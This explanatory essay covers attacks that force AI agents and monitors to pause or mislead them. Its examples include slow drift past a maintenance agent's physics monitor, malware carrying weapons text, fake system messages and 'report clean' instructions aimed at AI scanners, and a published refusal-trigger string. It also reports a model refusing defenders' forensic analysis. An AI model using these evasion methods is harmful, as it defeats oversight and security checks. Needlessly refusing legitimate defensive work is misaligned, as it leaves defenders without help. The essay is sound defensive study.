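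For this engine, the downward slack is −2 and the upward slack is 2, so the attacker can lower the estimate by 18 cycles or raise it by 22 without causing a pause. The slack in a given direction is negative when the unattacked estimate is already slightly past the anchor in that direction.

The same arithmetic shows which engines remain exposed. The agent orders immediate maintenance when the estimate is below about 53. If the anchor were 70 instead of 80, the attacker could lower the estimate to 50 and trigger that order, although the paper counts an engine with more than 60 cycles left as healthy. Suppressing maintenance on a failing engine, which the paper defines as one with fewer than 25 cycles left, is much harder. The rule calls for no action only when the estimate is above about 88, and with an anchor of 20, the attacker can raise it only to 40.

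### Calibration on whole engine histories

A developer could set the threshold at a value that 95% of the scores from clean windows stay below. With a history of five estimates, this method produced a monitor that paused on 14.0% of clean test windows instead of 5%. One pause can lead to others. If the estimate has really shifted, the monitor keeps the rejected value out of the history, so the next estimates will also differ from the outdated anchor. Neighbouring windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so a thousand of them provide far less independent evidence than a thousand non-overlapping windows would.

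*ConfGuard* instead treats each engine's whole history as one observation:

1. Set provisional thresholds from the clean windows of ten separate engines.
2. Multiply these thresholds by a number λ of at least 1. Run the monitor through each of m clean engine histories from beginning to end, and record L(λ), the share of windows on which it pauses.
3. For each engine, replace L(λ) with the highest share found at λ or any larger multiplier. Call this M(λ).
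4. Choose the smallest λ for which (M₁(λ) + … + Mₘ(λ) + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ.

Here ρ is the highest clean pause rate the operator will accept. If a new engine resembles the others, the monitor will then pause, on average, on at most a fraction ρ of its clean windows.

The method comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The added 1 stands for the new engine and pessimistically assumes that the monitor will pause on every one of that engine's windows. The third step is needed because a wider threshold doesn't always mean fewer pauses. Accepting one more odd estimate changes every later anchor, and some of those anchors may cause pauses that a narrower threshold would have avoided. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without such a correction, the expected error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

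With 50 engines and ρ = 5%, the 50 shares can total at most 0.05 × 51 − 1 = 1.55, an average of 3.1% per engine. The limit falls to zero with 19 engines. With fewer, no finite threshold qualifies, so the procedure returns a monitor that never pauses. A target of 1% requires at least 99 engines.

On the test engines, the monitor with a history of 30 paused on 2.7% of clean windows. The guarantee applies only to the average, and a tenth of the engines had rates of 7.6% or more. The guarantee also depends on the new engines resembling those used for calibration. In one simulation, the new engines switched between operating conditions that the calibration engines had never run under. The pause rate still averaged 4.0%, but it reached 6.1% in one of the ten repetitions.

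Wider thresholds also help attackers. In simulated fleets that ran until every engine failed, the calibration cut the clean pause rate from 9.8% to 3.3%, but it raised the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could cause needless maintenance without a pause from 7.6% to 12.3%.

### What one altered reading can achieve

*ConfGuard* calculates the exact best result an attacker can get by altering a single window after a clean history. The accepted estimates form an unbroken range, like 60 to 100 for the engine above, so the most harmful one is always at one end. The calculation assumes the attacker can move any estimate by up to 65 cycles.

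If the monitor only checks for impossible values, an attacker can cause needless maintenance in 52.9% of windows from healthy engines and suppress necessary maintenance in 15.1% of windows from failing ones. A history of 30 estimates reduces these shares to 4.6% and zero. The paper uses the attacker's "reach" to mean the share of windows in which an attack can succeed.

The simpler check paused on only 0.4% of clean windows, so part of the improvement could have come from pausing more often. On the ten engines used for the provisional thresholds, both monitors paused on about 4.5% of clean windows, and the gap was still wide, at 62.6% against 8.2%.

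The next table compares the monitor with other defences against needless maintenance, first under the fixed pattern and then under an adaptive attacker.

| Defence | Clean pause rate | Success of the fixed pattern | Success of the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Pausing when several networks disagree | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
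| Mahalanobis distance | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics monitor, 30 estimates | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector performed perfectly against the fixed pattern and the physics monitor did slightly worse, so a developer who tested only that attack would have chosen the detector. But the adaptive attacker could evade the detector on every window tried. The median undetected shift was 54 cycles, and the shifts were large enough to cause needless maintenance in about half of the windows. Like the image detectors described earlier, the detector has a threshold that limits how unusual the sensor data may look but sets no fixed limit on the estimate, whereas the physics monitor's threshold is itself a number of cycles.

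The results for the learned defences come from a search on 1,000 healthy windows, and a better search might find more damaging attacks. The physics monitor's 4.6% is an exact worst case for its stated budget, so the comparison, if anything, understates the monitor's advantage against a single altered window.

A harder NASA set has 248 test engines, six operating conditions and two kinds of fault. On this set, the simpler check left 80.8% of failing windows open to suppression, and the physics monitor left 9.9%. *ConfGuard* also used real data from an air-production unit on the Porto metro, with remaining life measured in days. Needless maintenance fell from 99.8% to 10.4% and suppression from 50.0% to 18.3%, but the clean pause rate was 7.5%, above the 5% target. The data covered only two failures, too few for the calibration guarantee. The rule called for immediate maintenance at 2 days,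 but the monitor tolerated a disagreement of 2.5 days, which was wider than the margin it was supposed to protect.

### An attacker who moves slowly

The limit on a single step protects the engine only while the history is genuine. An attacker can get around it by making a series of changes, each small enough to pass, because the accepted estimates become the history for the next comparison. The figures below show the share of healthy windows in which such an attacker can cause needless maintenance, alongside the figures for a single altered window.

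| Past estimates kept | Clean pause rate | One altered window | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (check for impossible values) | 0.4% | 52.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 84.8% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 63.8% |

The monitor that did best against a single altered window was the worst of the three history-keeping monitors against the persistent attacker. An attacker has to supply about half of the stored estimates to control the median. This takes three windows when the monitor stores five estimates, and about 16 when it stores 30.

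Once the history belongs to the attacker, each step can lower the estimate by the threshold plus the one cycle of normal wear. For an engine at the cap,

minimum number of steps = (125 − 53) / (threshold + 1)

which is about 3.4 for a history of 30. The monitor turns a sudden jump into a drift that leaves a visible downward run in the records, but nothing in the monitor reacts to that run.

The persistent attacker in these tests is idealised. It can produce any estimate that some allowed change to the sensors could produce, and it can plan again at every window. Even so, the 63.8% result gives little reason to prefer the physics monitor to the Mahalanobis detector against this kind of attacker. The detector's 50.4% comes from a different test and isn't directly comparable, but the detector keeps no history for an attacker to manipulate.

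Suppression looks less alarming, but mainly because of the network the researchers used. The persistent attacker suppressed maintenance in 22.1% of failing windows with every monitor and with no monitor. The attack could typically raise an estimate by only 8.8 cycles but lower one by 67. Basak and colleagues had no such difficulty raising their networks' estimates, so slow suppression could be a bigger threat with another network.

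*ConfGuard* tested a partial fix in which the anchor changes only when someone inspects the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5%, slightly higher than with no inspections, because an anchor that old no longer tracks the engine and the monitor has to accept a wider range.

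Another option is to add up small disagreements over time. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared checks on single readings with a cumulative test:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + size of the disagreement − δ)

The system raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold. The allowance δ absorbs ordinary noise. With a threshold of 20 and an allowance of 2, an attacker could accumulate at most 20 + 10 × 2 = 40 units of deviation in ten steps without an alarm. Checking each reading separately against the same threshold would allow 200.

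Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who always stays undetected, so they measured how the damage that attacker could do varied with the average time between false alarms. In a water-treatment testbed, the attacker made a tank seem less full than it was. Checks on single readings let the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

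The same test might work badly on the engines. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied it to the prediction errors of models that learn how their environment behaves, and it gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. The test assumes steady noise, which those errors didn't have. ConfGuard's estimates also become noisier once an engine starts to degrade. Calibrating on whole histories could limit false alarms, since it only requires running a monitor and counting its pauses. But the threshold might then be too wide to catch much.

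### What greater sensitivity costs

*ConfGuard* estimates that each pause costs $45, for half an hour of a maintenance planner's time. Its cost table covers only the monitor with five past estimates, tested against the persistent attacker, so it doesn't include the cost of the 4.6% result.

When the monitor was allowed to pause on up to 5% of clean windows, it paused on 3.0% of them and added $1.33 to the cost of the average decision. The attacker succeeded in 86.8% of healthy windows. Raising the limit to 10% increased the added cost to $2.90 and lowered the attacker's success rate to 84.0%. At 20%, the monitor paused on 16.5% of clean windows, the added cost was $7.44, and the attacker still succeeded in 77.5% of healthy windows. Over 10,000 decisions, raising the limit from 5% to 20% would cost an extra $61,100 and reduce the attacker's success rate by about nine percentage points.

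Lowering the threshold changes so little because it limits the size of each step, and this attacker can take more steps. Between the 5% and 20% settings, the threshold falls from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles. By the formula above, the minimum drift from the cap then takes about 6.1 steps instead of 3.8. The extra pauses give the operator two or three more cycles.

### When the agent's order doesn't match the estimate

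An attacker who plants text in a manual doesn't tamper with the sensors, so the estimate stays correct and the physics monitor has nothing to detect. A second check covers this case by comparing the agent's order with the one the decision rule gives for the same estimate. In one example, a planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order an immediate replacement for an engine with an estimate of 70. The agent reports the 70 accurately, so a check on the number alone would pass. The second check rejects the order because the rule calls for an inspection.

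With the language model Qwen3-14B and a defensive prompt, planted text produced the urgency the attacker wanted in 29% of cases, and in none when the second check was added. *ConfGuard* notes that this follows from the design, since the check rejects exactly the orders that count as successful attacks. The monitors gave almost no protection to other parts of the order. Attempts to alter part numbers, technicians or scheduling succeeded 18% of the time without the monitors and 16% with them.

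The second check also rejected many decisions when there was no attack. In 41% of cases, the model chose an urgency that didn't match the rule, usually by ordering an inspection when the rule called for more decisive action. If every mismatch had gone to a person, the complete system would have paused on 46% of clean decisions. The developers let the agent try once more after a rejection, which cut the rate to 8%. The physics monitor caused all the remaining pauses. Its pause rate was higher than the usual 2.7% because these tests used only windows from after an engine had begun to degrade.

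The retry made sensor attacks more effective. With the physics monitor off, the fixed pattern caused harmful orders in 54% of cases without the second check and 88% with it. In 102 of 300 attacked cases, the model had cautiously chosen a harmless inspection. The second check rejected this choice because the falsified estimate indicated that maintenance was needed immediately, and the retry led the agent to issue the harmful order. With both monitors running, the pattern succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 8% for the physics monitor alone.

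The effect on cost is larger when the attacker hides failing engines. The paper prices a missed failure at $50,000. In these attacks, the complete system cost an average of $205 per decision without the retry and $840 with it, although only 2.5% of the attacks succeeded. The retry saves reviewers' time by relying on the estimate, so it gives more power to anyone who can falsify the estimate. The paper suggests dropping the retry for engines close to failure, but doesn't test this.

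### Forcing the monitor to pause

*ConfGuard* also fitted a sensor pattern to push the score above the threshold. The monitor then paused on 96.1% of queries with 30 past estimates and on 98.8% with five.

At $45 each, pauses cost about $43 per decision under attack, and the agent does almost no useful work. For a team that handles 200 decisions a day, pauses at the clean rate of 2.7% take less than three hours a day. Under attack, they would take 96 hours, which is full-time work for twelve people.

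The paper's reply is that operators will easily notice such an attack. That depends on the attacker disturbing most of the fleet. If the attacker forces pauses on one engine in a hundred, the pause rate across the fleet rises only from 2.3% to about 3.2%, which could easily pass for normal variation. Even if operators notice the attack, they still don't know which engines are healthy, so people have to inspect the engines or find trustworthy readings.

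*ConfGuard* proposes monitoring the fleet's pause rate with a statistical test and limiting how many pauses each engine can cause, but it evaluates neither. The test would have to account for clustering among clean pauses. It would also have to examine each engine as well as the whole fleet, because a single engine at 96% would stand out even when the fleet average looks normal.

A limit on pauses per engine protects the maintenance planners' time, but the system needs a rule for an engine that has reached its limit. If the system fails open, an attacker can force pauses until the engine reaches its limit and then send the false estimate. If it fails closed, the attacker can use the same forced pauses to stop maintenance decisions for that engine. The paper says that any deployment needs a policy for this situation but doesn't specify one.

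## Deciding what a pause leads to: lessons from AI malware scanners

Developers of malware scanners also need a policy for files the scanner hasn't checked. A language model may decline to read a file, and a careless rule can then let malware in.

A scanner of this kind extracts the readable text from a file and asks a language model whether the file is malicious. Ordinary code then acts on the reply. Suppose that the code follows this rule:

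if the reply is "malicious", block the file; otherwise, accept it

When the model refuses to answer, its reply isn't "malicious", so the code accepts the file. The attacker only has to stop the model before it reaches the malicious part, without persuading it that the file is harmless, which the comments in Cloudflare's study tried to do.

The code therefore needs a third outcome, "not checked", and a reliable way to recognise it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, a refusal by the safety classifiers arrives as a successful response, with a field giving the reason for stopping. Monitoring that counts only errors will miss it, and batch results list a refused request as "succeeded". Checking the field isn't enough either, because when the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. It is safer to accept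 a file only when the model has returned a complete verdict in an agreed format, and to treat every other reply as "not checked".

An agent that decides which checks to run can lose all of them at once. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that if the agent refuses at the first step, it calls no tools and saves no evidence. The record can then look like a normal completion unless the surrounding code treats the stop as an error.

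### Malware written to stop the scanner

On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages for biological research in under a minute, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. These versions contained a worm that steals passwords and access keys from programmers' machines. A public malware record, OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP.

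Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* gives the first-hand description of the planted text. The worm's JavaScript file opens with a long comment, followed by the malicious code. The comment contains fake system instructions and material chosen to violate a model's content policy. This material is about nuclear and biological weapons, according to Schneier's (2026) *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. Socket thinks the text can cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines", which feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted data.

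Later that month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a backdoor for Apple computers with 38 fabricated system messages inside its program file. The messages reported expired access tokens, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. They also imitated the formatting that an analysis tool uses to separate its instructions from the data it passes to a model. An agent that mistook them for real might abandon the analysis because its session appeared to have failed. SentinelLABS links the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

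The Python comment targeted a model's rules about dangerous content, whereas most of the macOS messages targeted an agent's judgment of whether it can still work properly. Making the content rules less sensitive would do little to stop the second kind of attack.

In August, the security company ESET disclosed a script with a simpler version of the Python trick, and it published a fuller account in September. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that used it in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program unique to this group that fetches more malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group usually targets transport and energy organisations and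 has handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The group may have had a particular scanner in mind, but a comment is so easy to add that the group could just as well have been guessing.

ESET also describes two related tricks. In the Python campaign, StepSecurity found text instructing models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, so the attackers were trying to create false familiarity as well as force a pause. In a separate case, a JavaScript package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious script. The scanner should treat such a file as unchecked, like the oversized scripts in Cloudflare's study, even if the model returns a clear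 verdict.

### Intent and success

These cases show what the attackers intended, but none of the first-hand reports names a scanner that let the malware through because of the planted text. Endor Labs says it quarantined all six Python packages within 30 minutes, but this is the company's own claim, and it doesn't show whether the comment fooled other scanners. Socket's AI scanner flagged another package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the file with the comment, so the detection doesn't show that the scanner can resist the trick.

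Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, states that Claude halted its analysis during a test by researchers. This claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Socket's account of the later packages mentions no such test, and Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* says the planted text "might" stop cursory checks. Even if Claude did stop, what the scanner did next would determine whether the malware got through.

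The lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that the trick fails, because these reports cover malware that somebody caught. A file that got past a scanner and was never noticed would not appear in them.

Controlled tests are more informative. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families for Cisco Talos, a security research group. The samples date from January 2025 to July 2026, and all contain text meant to influence automated analysis. The most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

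This figure describes the best techniques, so a typical one presumably does worse. It also isn't a rate of forced pauses, because Fetterman's category includes requests for a clean verdict. Still, a one-in-three success rate is attractive for something that takes the attacker a few lines of text. FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four families, contains a comment describing the script as merely a prime number generator. Fetterman found this comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

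The 84 samples don't show how common the practice is, because the search that finds them looks for kinds of text its designers already know about. Talos uses a tool called CAIRN, which searches file metadata for traces such as embedded prompts and text written to evade AI scanners, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the planted text, since a model can't read it unless it is in plain language. This is true in principle, but defenders have to look for it. The macOS backdoor carried about 3.5 kilobytes of fake messages, yet a month after it was uploaded to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, SentinelLABS reported that none of the static engines there detected it.

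### Anthropic's refusal-test string

A request for help with a nuclear weapon may or may not stop a particular model. For a time, attackers had a more reliable option, because Anthropic had published a string of characters that always made Claude refuse.

The string had a legitimate purpose. A safety classifier can cut off a response halfway through, and an application has to handle the partial text without an explanation. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that the string let developers test this without writing a request that broke the rules.

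The string worked wherever it appeared in the text sent to the model. An attacker could put it in a support ticket, a code comment or a log file and wait for a Claude-based agent to read it. Adding the string to any input pushed that input over the threshold τ, so the attacker's reach was practically unlimited. SentinelLABS reports that leaked code from Shai-Hulud, the worm family behind the Python campaign, contained the string to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the code.

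The halt persisted because language models don't remember earlier messages, so chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new one. If the string arrived in the third message, the application sent it again with the fourth and fifth, and the classifier stopped those too. If an application stored its conversations and reloaded them later, one poisoned entry could block every future request until somebody removed it.

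Frichette also describes how an attacker could evade a system by stopping it. On a service where Claude checks users' sessions for rule violations, a user could plant the string in their own session to stop the check, without causing an outage that anyone else would notice.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched this behaviour as of May 2026, and the string no longer works. But the refusals didn't need the string to persist. Anthropic's guide still tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused a refusal, or clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. The episode also suggests that a test switch built into a pause trigger should be a setting that only the developer's own code can change, because anyone who can write to the agent can copy a piece of text.

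### Holding or releasing an unchecked item

A scanner that fails open accepts files it couldn't check. This protects availability, since an outsider can't stop a company's software updates by making the model refuse. But it also lets malware through unchecked if the malware can make the model refuse, which is what GuardBreaker was designed to do.

If the scanner fails closed, blocking any file it refuses to analyze, attackers can no longer get malware through by causing a refusal, although planted text can still get the scanner to label a malicious file clean. Failing closed also creates a new risk, because someone could plant refusal-triggering text in other people's files to get them blocked. For example, a contributor to a popular software project could add such text to its documentation, and every company with a fail-closed scanner might then hold back the project's next security fix.

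The developer can make different choices for different actions. A scanner could let an unchecked package run on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, but refuse to install it where it could reach the company's access keys. Work on the package could then continue without giving the worm any passwords or keys to steal.

Fetterman recommends treating text inside a sample as evidence, so an attempt to influence the scanner counts against the file. A request for nuclear weapons advice, for example, has no obvious place in an installation script. But some harmless files contain similar material, such as test data for safety classifiers or articles about this attack. The text therefore justifies a closer look but not an automatic permanent block, which would give attackers an easy way to get other people's work banned.

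### How much to stop

The developer also has to decide how much work a pause interrupts. Stopping only the current action limits the damage from one planted sentence. Olejnik recommends isolating items so that a refusal on one can't suppress a whole batch. If a scanner puts 50 files into a single conversation and the third contains a trigger, the remaining 47 may go unread. If each file has its own conversation, the scanner loses only that file's verdict.

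An agent that continues after a blocked action gives an attacker more attempts. If planted instructions have led the agent to email a confidential file and a guard blocks the email, the agent may next try to upload the file to a website. Ending the session removes the instructions, as long as the next session doesn't load the document that contains them. But if a pause ends the session, anyone who can trigger one can stop the whole job.

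What a pause leads to should depend on what caused it. If the scanner can't read one file, there is little reason to stop scanning the others. If there are signs that somebody has taken control of the scanner, the whole session should stop, because every later action is suspect. An attacker can try to fake those signs too, so the evidence should come from a source outside the text the scanner is reading, such as a log of the actions it has attempted.

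### Removing the text that caused the pause

The test string was so disruptive because it persisted, and removing the offending text addresses that. A simple filter is enough for a fixed string, and both Frichette and Olejnik recommend filtering text before it reaches the model. Filtering works less well for a request about weapons, which an attacker can word in many ways.

A scanner that removes a trigger may also remove malicious code that it should have analysed. It can usually strip ordinary comments from a copy of a program and analyse the rest, since comments don't affect what the program does. But if it drops the whole passage around a trigger, attackers have a reason to put the trigger next to the malicious code. ESET expects a similar trick, in which attackers disguise malicious code as confidential information so that the analysis skips it.

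An office agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a document contains a real legal hold, and an employee who wants the document sent out adds text that makes the model refuse. If the application then deletes the document from the conversation and continues, the agent loses the warning along with the planted text. The application should keep a record of what it removed and block any action that depends on the missing material until another check has examined it.

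### Trying a different model

Anthropic's guide advises developers to retry a refused request on another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse again. This helps against planted text that affects only one model, and also when nobody has planted anything. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response to the breach.

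Explaining the situation to the same model may not help. Scale Labs found that models seemed somewhat more likely to assist when a defender described an incident already under way, but this advantage disappeared when the defender used attack vocabulary or said they had authorisation. Scale Labs calls the result a "safety-induced denial-of-service".

A fallback also lets the attacker influence which model makes the decision. Suppose the main model misses 5% of malicious files and a cheaper fallback misses 20%. An attacker who can reliably make the main model refuse raises the share of malware that gets through from 5% to 20%, even though the scanner never accepts an unchecked file. The developer can prevent this by letting the fallback block files but not clear them, or by choosing a fallback that performs as well as the main model on hostile files. Both models may also refuse a file for the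 same reason, so the scanner still needs a rule for files that neither has checked.

Retrying can also remove useful caution, as when ConfGuard's second attempt turned harmless inspection orders into harmful ones. A scanner should record the first refusal and pass it on with the second model's verdict.

A more drastic option is to relax the safeguards. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that security teams should be able to set their own guardrails and temporarily remove some of them when authorised. The argument is strong for a scanner that can only return one of a few fixed verdicts, because rules against explaining how to build weapons add little protection there. It is weaker for an agent that can write and run programs, because anyone who gained access to the unrestricted mode would have a more dangerous tool.

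### Using a different kind of check

Planted sentences don't affect a program that doesn't interpret language. Socket lists several checks that still work on the Python packages. Some search a file for known patterns, some measure how random its contents look, which can reveal scrambled code, and others apply rules about what the code does. Olejnik suggests marking a refused item as "assessment incomplete" and sending it to a filter that doesn't use a language model. Juraj Janosik of ESET told Help Net Security that some of these checks may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

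Malware authors have exploited weaknesses in these checks for decades. They scramble code so that pattern searches fail, or make it behave harmlessly when it detects a test machine. Sending a file to a conventional check doesn't guarantee detection, as the antivirus engines that missed the macOS backdoor show. But an attacker now has to get the same file past two kinds of defence, and text that stops a language model doesn't help against the conventional one.

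Attackers can also target the second check if it is slow or expensive. ESET warns that they could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that require human review. Cisco Talos says that when an agent investigating a security incident refuses, the refusal should go to a person, but that this takes time and may give an intruder the "breathing room" to finish. Automated checks should therefore handle as many refused items as they can before any reach a reviewer.

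### The case for stopping anyway

All of these responses leave an attacker some way to cause trouble. The main argument against making the system pause less often is that a pause can usually be undone, while a wrong action sometimes can't. A company that holds back a harmless package for an hour can install it an hour later. If it installs the worm, it can change its passwords and keys, but it can't take back data that the attackers have already copied. Socket points out that a single stolen token could also let the attackers publish more malicious packages and spread the damage to other companies.

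A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let p be the share of paused items that are harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful item through, and D the cost of holding a harmless one until another check clears it. If that check catches the harmful items, holding is cheaper on average when

p · L > (1 − p) · D

If, for example, L were $50,000 and D were $50, holding would be cheaper if more than about one in 1,000 paused items were harmful. Knowing only that most pauses are false alarms would therefore not give a developer a reason to fail open.

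However, an attacker can change p. Suppose that a scanner normally pauses on 1,000 files a month, of which 10 are harmful. With p at 1%, it should hold them all. The attacker then submits 20,000 harmless files containing text that causes a refusal. This lowers p to about 0.05%, and under the formula the scanner should now release every paused file, including any malware that the attacker sends next.

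Making holds cheaper is better than releasing the files. If an automated check can clear a harmless file for $1 instead of $50, holding remains cheaper than releasing until the harmful share of files falls below about 0.002%. The attacker would need to submit roughly half a million files to push it that low. The developer can also limit how many unchecked files each account may submit, so the flood uses up the attacker's own allowance.

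## When stopping is itself dangerous: vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants

A scanner that holds a harmless file for an hour usually causes only an hour's delay, but the harm from a driverless car halting needlessly in a traffic lane depends on where the car is and what is behind it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites an analysis in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That share doesn't prove that needless braking caused the collisions, but in 2023 the US road safety regulator investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking that had led to several collisions of this kind. The regulator closed the case after Cruise corrected its software.

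An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its safety system orders a climb or a descent instead, and a false order takes the aircraft off its planned path. In a chemical plant, a reaction may keep giving off heat after production stops, so a shutdown that also cuts the cooling pumps could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't continue a trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that the vehicle reaches through a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. Reasons for the manoeuvre include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, and conditions the system wasn't designed for.

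A "minimal risk condition" is the one with the lowest risk still available, which may be high. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) separates two meanings of the term that people often confuse. The attainable condition is the best that the driving system can manage in its present state. The expected condition is what one could reasonably expect, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. A burst tyre lowers that expectation, but a fault in the driving software doesn't. If faulty software can only stop in the middle lane when a sound system would have reached the shoulder, it has reached the attainable condition but fallen short of the expected one.

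A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance proposed for the regulation, which lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes but prescribes none of them. SAE's *ADS* (2026), the engineering association's comment on the draft from April, noted that manufacturers wouldn't have to report a vehicle that made such a stop in an unsafe place. Under a reporting rule like that, an attacker could make many cars stop in their lanes without any failure appearing in the reports.

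China's mandatory standard, published in July 2026, is more specific. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in cars that rely on a person to take over when asked, the system must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### Traffic cones and a mistaken self-check

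In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The California State Assembly mentions this as an example of deliberate immobilisation. The activists could force the cars to pause without any access beyond the street. The cone presumably registered as an obstacle or blocked a sensor's view, and the car then stood still until somebody intervened.

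Most of the defences in the image research don't help here, because they limit how far a small, hidden change can move a score. The cone is large and real, so a car that detects it is correct. A remote operator may be able to see the cone on camera but can't remove it, so the practical remedy is to send someone quickly. The attack stays limited because the activists need one cone, and one visit, for every car.

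Another Californian case involved no attacker. In October 2021, a test vehicle run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting itself down. Investigators found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the vehicle's location. The self-check was ordinary code comparing numbers, and its false alarm led to a dangerous response, because the system switched off while the car was moving. Pony.ai corrected the code, which removed that false alarm. California's 2026 rules also address the response, by requiring manufacturers to describe how a vehicle will come to a controlled stop when the driving system fails.

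Driving on after a stop can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A rule of always clearing the lane would be as unsafe as always staying put.

### A fleet that asks for help all at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

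Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse cars with stops. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* uses the figure for stoppages, and one car can stop many times.

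Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In normal traffic, cars ask for help at different times and for different reasons, so a small team can answer them all. A power cut makes hundreds of cars ask at once. A low pause rate on ordinary days does not rule out such a surge.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* covers a hearing at which Waymo disclosed that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. Those two figures, combined with some invented ones, can illustrate how such a backlog behaves.

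Suppose that each request takes an employee one minute, and that a car normally drives for an hour between requests. The 2,500 cars then keep about 41 of the 70 employees busy. Now a power cut hits a city with 500 of the cars, which start asking after every five minutes of driving. If T is the time a car stands still for each request, including the minute with the employee, then

requests per minute = 500 / (5 + T) + 2,000 / (60 + T)

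The team can answer 70 requests a minute. With T at 1 minute, the cars would send about 116 a minute, so a queue builds up until enough cars are waiting to bring the rate of new requests down to 70. That happens when T is about 7.4 minutes. About 300 of the 500 cars in the city are then standing still at any moment.

| Situation in the affected city | Standing time per request | Cars standing at any moment |
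|---|---|---|
| 500 cars, a request every 5 minutes of driving | 7.4 minutes | about 300 |
| 500 cars, a request every 10 minutes | 3.1 minutes | about 120 |
| 500 cars, a request every 15 minutes | 1 minute | about 30 |
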